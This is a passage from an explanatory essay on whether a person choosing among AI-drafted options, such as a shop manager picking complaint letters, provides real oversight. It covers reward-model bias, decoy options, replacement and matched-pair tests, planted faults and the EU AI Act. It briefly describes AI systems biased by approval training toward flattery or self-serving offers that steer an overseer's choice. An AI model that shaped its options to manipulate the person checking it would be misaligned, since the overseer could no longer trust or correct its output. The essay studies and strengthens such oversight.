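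A manager gains less from choosing when the options are similar in worth, but these studies measure similarity in meaning. Two letters that differ only in whether they offer £40 or £400 would score as almost identical, though the manager would care a great deal which one went out. Four letters with very different wording could also be equally useless. The studies are good evidence that AI options often share a main idea, but they don't measure how much a manager would gain by choosing among them.

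Another finding by Jiang and colleagues supports live choice more directly. They collected ratings from 25 people for each answer and compared the averages with the scores of leading reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because small differences are harder for any judge to rank. Still, an approval score seems least reliable when drafts are nearly tied.

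Jiang and colleagues did not settle what causes the sameness. Approval training probably contributes, since a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, found less variety after RLHF than after training on example answers. Researchers who developed a prompting method called verbalized sampling attribute part of the sameness to raters' preference for familiar text.

As with flattery, training can magnify a slight preference for the familiar. Suppose a model uses one of two equally useful ideas 60% of the time. If that idea scores half a point higher because it sounds familiar, strong training (λ = 0.25) raises its share to 92%.

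When drafts are alike, choosing among many of them may achieve little. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) used a learned score to pick the best of 16 answers to each of 400 requests, once for adult readers and once for children. An AI judge then compared each pick with another of the 16, chosen at random. The picks won 383 comparisons and lost 275, a 58% win rate excluding ties. For adult readers the rate was only 54%, close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance.

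Wiliński and colleagues inspected the answers, found little variety, and suggested that this plausibly explained the result. But a poor selector would produce the same result. They had trained the score to distinguish expert answers from the model's own, not to rank the model's answers against each other. A person might have seen differences that the score didn't capture.

### Widening the menu

The simplest way to get more variety is to ask for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request, such as telling the model it was a poet known for avoiding clichés. All five increased the measured variety. Among the answers they could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39%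 and 45%. They didn't test whether the answers were any good.

The manager could ask specifically for one letter that offers a replacement, one that offers a refund, and one that asks for photographs. This takes more effort, and it works only if the manager knows which differences matter.

The manager can also reject the whole menu and ask again. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) points out that a proposer learns about the chooser from each rejection and might change its offer. It also describes a known result that sellers can lose all their bargaining power if they can't commit to a final offer and both sides are patient. But a manager with forty complaints to answer before lunch isn't patient, and may accept the second letter whatever it says.

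Editing gives the manager more power than picking does, even if the manager rarely edits. Suppose changing the amount in a letter takes effort worth £20. The manager will edit any offer more than £20 away from £100, so the system can offer at most £120. The right to edit has the same effect as adding the £120 letter to the menu. That right offers much less protection against a bad computer program, which the manager can't rewrite. Edits can also do harm, as in the classification experiment where experts did worse when they could give answers that weren't on the menu.

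Using several proposers helps if their biases differ. Suppose training has left one system favouring £200 in compensation and another favouring none. Each can influence the result only by offering an amount closer to £100 than the other does, so both offers end up near £100. If the second system favours £180 instead, neither has any reason to go below £160, and the manager is no better off than with one system. But if each provider earned a fee whenever the manager picked its letter, they would compete even if their systems had the same bias.

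*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues more generally that someone who uses several differently misaligned models can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model, provided that the person's aims are close to some mixture of the models' aims. In the shop example, an equal mixture of £200 and £0 gives £100, but no mixture of £200 and £180 comes close to £100.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies many users with different preferences. Under a weak condition of this kind, each user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned model if providers tailor their systems to individual users. If every provider must offer everyone the same system, the models may give users no useful information.

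These are mathematical results, and real models may not differ in the right ways. Jiang and colleagues found similarities between models from different companies, which suggests that some of the models' biases may also be similar. The shop would have to pay for each system, and the manager would have more letters to read. It might be cheaper to give one system opposite instructions, such as to write one letter that favours the customer and one that favours the shop.

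Improving the fallback outcome helps even when the manager never uses it. If the shop raised the automatic voucher from £40 to £80, the system could offer at most £120 instead of £160. The manager would still accept, and the shop would save £40 on that complaint. But some fallback outcomes cost money to maintain. If the shop paid someone £1,000 a month to be available to write replies by hand, and this also saved £40 per affected complaint, the shop would save money overall only if more than 25 complaints a month were affected.

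The manager also has to know what happens if they choose none of the options. Ie and colleagues include "choose nothing" as an option on every menu in their model. The shop's screen could do the same, with a button labelled "Send none of these (customer gets an £80 voucher)".

A longer menu also gives the manager more chances to choose wrongly. Viappiani and Boutilier show that if people make mistakes, adding an option that is worse than another for everybody can reduce a menu's value. If the manager picks each wrong letter 10% of the time, the menu with the faster replacement and the refund is worth 8.8, and adding the slower replacement lowers its value to 8.5.

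They also calculated an upper limit on the average loss from such mistakes if people's choices follow the formula that reward models use. The limit is 0.28 points with two options, 0.60 with four and 1.10 with ten. The real loss is usually smaller, because people make most of their mistakes between options that are almost equally good.

This formula assumes that adding an option never changes the relative odds of choosing between two others, which Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge is controversial. It therefore leaves out decoys, which are options that make another option look better. For example, a letter offering £220 could make the £160 letter seem moderate. A manager who decides on £100 before opening the menu is probably harder to influence this way.

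## Testing whether a live choice works as a check

A shop can give its manager a varied set of letters to choose from, an easy way to reject them all and plenty of time to read, and still not know whether the manager's choices help customers until it measures their effect. It needs one test for how well the manager picks among acceptable letters and another for how well the manager catches rare bad ones.

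### The replacement test

The most direct test is to replace some of the manager's picks and see what happens. For each complaint, the shop records four picks from the same menu:

- the manager's pick
- the draft with the highest approval score
- a draft drawn at random
- the predicted choice, from a model trained on the manager's earlier picks.

The customer can receive only one letter, so after the manager has chosen, software selects one of the four picks at random and sends it. The manager shouldn't see the approval scores or the prediction before choosing, because they could influence the choice. The manager should also be able to veto any draft that might do serious harm. The software should then leave that draft out of all four picks, so the test measures the value of the manager's choice but not of the veto.

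The shop then compares outcomes that it chose in advance, such as whether the customer complains again within 60 days and how much the complaint costs in total. It can't judge the letters by approval, because grading by the manager would favor the manager's picks, and grading by the reward model would favor the top-scored drafts. A new panel of readers might share the annotators' blind spots, as the evaluators recruited by Wen and colleagues seem to have done. Even a satisfaction survey the next day would mostly measure approval, since the customer wouldn't yet know whether the new table would arrive.

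The test is slow. Suppose a second complaint follows 20% of top-scored drafts and 15% of the manager's picks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the shop needs about 900 letters of each kind. With four kinds, that takes 18 months at 200 complaints a month. The shop can save time by comparing only these two picks and randomising only when they differ. If they are the same draft on 60% of menus, the whole difference comes from the other 40%, where the gap is 12.5 percentage points. The shop then needs only about 300 of those menus, which it will have in under four months.

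A manager whose pick has only a one-in-four chance of going out may take less care over it, which would make live choice look less useful than it is. The two-way comparison also helps with this problem, because the manager's pick goes out 80% of the time.

### Why agreement rates don't help

A shop can't tell whether a manager's choices add anything just by counting how often the manager agrees with the machine. Suppose two managers each handle 200 complaints a month and send the top-scored draft 90% of the time, so each departs from it 20 times. One clicks the first draft on the screen and occasionally hits the wrong button. The other reads everything and departs from the top draft only for a good reason, such as the broken lift. If the second manager's departures save £60 each, they are worth £1,200 a month, while the first manager's are worth nothing.

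Low agreement is no more informative than high agreement. Someone who picked at random from four drafts would match the machine's choice only 25% of the time. The better and weaker bail judges overruled the algorithm about equally often.

### Reading the results

The replacement test has four main possible results:

| The manager's picks | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Do no better than random drafts | The drafts are about equally good, or the manager can't tell which are better | Vary the menu more, or keep only the veto |
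| Beat random drafts but not the top-scored ones | The manager and the score recognise the same merits | Send the top-scored draft |
| Beat both, but not the predicted choices | The manager has standards that the score lacks, but a model has learned them | Send the predicted choice, and ask the manager about a random sample |
| Beat all three | The manager has knowledge or preferences that neither model has | Keep the live choice |

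If the manager does no better than random but the top-scored drafts do, the options differ and the manager is missing the difference. A manager who does clearly worse than random is probably misreading clues. A model's prediction of the manager's choice may also be better than the actual choice, because a model trained on many picks can leave out the effects of hurry and tiredness.

A small test can easily produce the first result by mistake. With 50 letters of each kind, the margin of error in the earlier example is about 15 percentage points, so the test would probably miss a real advantage of five points. Any result applies only to the manager and proposer tested, so the shop should repeat the test after a major update to either model.

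### Swapping judgements between matched cases

Some organisations can't replace an expert's decisions. A hospital can't send patients home at random to find out whether its doctors were right to admit them. In their 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues designed a test that needs only past records. It works as follows:

1. Collect past cases, each with the algorithm's inputs, the expert's judgement and the eventual outcome.
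2. Pair cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
3. Count the expert's errors.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements. Then count the errors again.
5. Repeat the previous step many times, for example 1,000.
6. Calculate how often the swapped judgements did at least as well as the real ones, counting only half of the ties.

If the expert used only the information that the algorithm had, swapping their judgements between two cases with identical inputs shouldn't increase errors on average. If the real judgements contain fewer errors than almost all the swapped versions, the expert probably used other information.

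Alur and colleagues applied this test to the emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, whose doctors were less accurate overall than a simple rule based on the risk score. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts in the score. For most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed admission. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs, and someone guessing would do at least that well about once in 18 billion attempts.

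The test can work with fewer cases, but not many fewer. With only 100 pairs, six were informative and the doctors were right in five of them, a result that would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

In each informative pair, a swap creates or removes both a needless admission and a wrongful discharge. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on how much worse one thinks a wrongful discharge is than a needless admission. But the test is better at detecting extra information than at measuring its value. Random swapping would have added about 40 errors among the 2,000 patients, or two percentage points.

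Alur and colleagues list as a limitation that an expert's decision may affect the outcome. They consider this a smaller problem in the hospital, because a specialist usually decided on treatment after the emergency doctor had admitted the patient, and readmissions revealed many of the wrong discharges. It would be a serious problem in the shop, because a letter the manager rejects is never sent, so nobody learns whether it would have worked.

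The shop could avoid this problem by combining the two tests. During the replacement test, the manager would mark every draft as good or doubtful before the software chose one to send. The shop could then pair sent letters that had the same approval score. Suppose there are 30 pairs in which the manager marked one letter good and the other doubtful, and only one of the two led to a second complaint. If the letter marked good was the one without a second complaint in 20 of those pairs, a manager who was only guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

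Matching on the approval score is easier than finding two customers who wrote nearly identical emails, but it can support only the weaker conclusion that the manager adds something to this score. A better model might get the same information from the emails.

### Planted faults

Neither test measures how well the manager catches rare disasters. If one letter in 10,000 admits liability, a shop that sends 2,400 letters a year will get one about every four years. To measure how often the manager catches such letters, the shop has to plant bad ones, as Anthropic did when it showed each tester a dangerous command.

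Airports do this routinely with a system called threat image projection. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. It also records every hit and miss.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' hit rates on these images with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

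Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images, so the planted images overstated how well people detect real objects. Results may also vary greatly between places, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners.

The gap exists partly because some planted images look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 images from an airport. In about one in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate for planted images would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the flaw explains only a small part of the gap.

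A planted letter could have the same flaw. If the shop's owner writes it by hand, the manager may notice the change of style instead of the fault. The owner would do better to alter a deadline or an amount in one of the proposer's own drafts. The shop should also replace its planted letters regularly. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images.

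About 100 planted images per screener were enough to rank screeners roughly, with 70% of the variation in their scores reflecting real differences. By the last half-year, the number needed had risen to 189 as the screeners became more alike. Decisions about an individual, such as whether to require retraining, need more images. A shop with one manager only needs a rough catch rate. If it plants faults in 3% of its letters, it will have 20 results in a little over three months. A manager who catches 14% of faults would find about three of the 20, and one who catches 60% would find about twelve, so 20 results are enough to tell them apart.

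The shop also has to count the good letters that the manager rejects, because a manager who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. The airport's system didn't provide a usable measure of false alarms. The software must stop any planted letter that the manager approves.

Planting faults may also improve detection by making faults less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from adding planted targets to a search task. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen everything. Planting may still help, since the second screener may also have improved detection, but a team that can afford a second reader might do just as well with one. Planted faults can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is told that a suspicious bag contains no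 planted threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

### Where to direct limited attention

A manager who misses many planted faults may just have too much to check. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a decision to send to a person after an AI system has assessed them all. They used reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity.

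Under their simplest model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

(weight of the aspect in the final decision)² × (variation in the person's judgement that the AI's scores don't predict).

This formula doesn't include the size of the disagreement between the person and the AI. If the AI always rates a letter's warmth two points higher than the manager would, the shop can subtract two points without asking the manager. But if the AI gives almost every offer a 7 for suitability while the manager's ratings range from 3 to 10, only the manager can say how suitable each offer is.

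Tan and colleagues tested the rule by predicting the average score, from 1 to 10, that reviewers gave each paper. Predictions based on human judgements of all ten aspects had an average error of 0.481 points. Predictions based on scores from GPT-5-mini, a small AI model, had an error of about 0.70, which fell to 0.475 when those scores were combined with human judgements of the three most valuable aspects. For every paper, these were the evidence for its claims, its originality and its significance. Asking people to judge the aspects where the AI seemed most likely to disagree with them worked much less well.

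The result is probably optimistic. The reviewers never rated the ten aspects, so a language model inferred their judgements of each aspect from the same reviews that contained the scores. When the researchers used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still provided about 89% to 95% of the improvement from all ten. The study also measured success by reviewers' approval, not by whether the papers' findings held up, so the rule could direct attention away from a fault that reviewers usually miss.

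The rule can also miss rare but serious matters. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it. In the shop, it would probably leave legal liability out of the manager's checks for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend that a person always check such subjects, whatever the rule selects, and that a random sample of cases get a full human review, which could reveal faults in the parts that people normally skip.

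### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
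- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as education and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Lawmakers postponed the deadlines in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and most still aren't. A system that drafts a furniture shop's letters probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

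Article 14 covers several conditions for a useful live choice, including the power to refuse. But it doesn't require a replacement test, a matched-pair test or planted faults, and it sets no minimum catch rate. The EU's baggage screening rules are stricter. According to Buser and colleagues, they require extra training for screeners who catch too few planted images.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will assume that displaying a warning satisfies the Act's awareness requirement. They argue that providers' measures must actually reduce over-reliance, because the Act requires effective oversight. The Act places this duty on the provider, although the organisation using the system controls the workload and many other causes of over-reliance.

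Violations would be hard to prove. A single bad decision isn't enough to prove that someone relies too much on a machine, and people may disagree about which decisions were bad. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, an AI system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer might still consider the selection fair. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers will require anything so expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the timing of decisions for signs of inattention.

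European data protection law depends more on what happens in practice. In a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that a decision can count as automated even when a person has the power to make it, if the machine's result was decisive. A company could therefore comply with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions by the court's standard. However, a decisive score doesn't prove that the person added nothing, since someone who checks carefully may agree with a good score nearly every time.

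Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies can therefore do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that evidence.

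The Colorado social workers made better choices with a risk score than without one, so the evidence about people is more mixed than this criticism suggests. But that result supports Green's proposal, because nobody could have known it without the trial. The county ran the trial while its teams were deciding real cases, so at least some public agencies can produce this kind of evidence.
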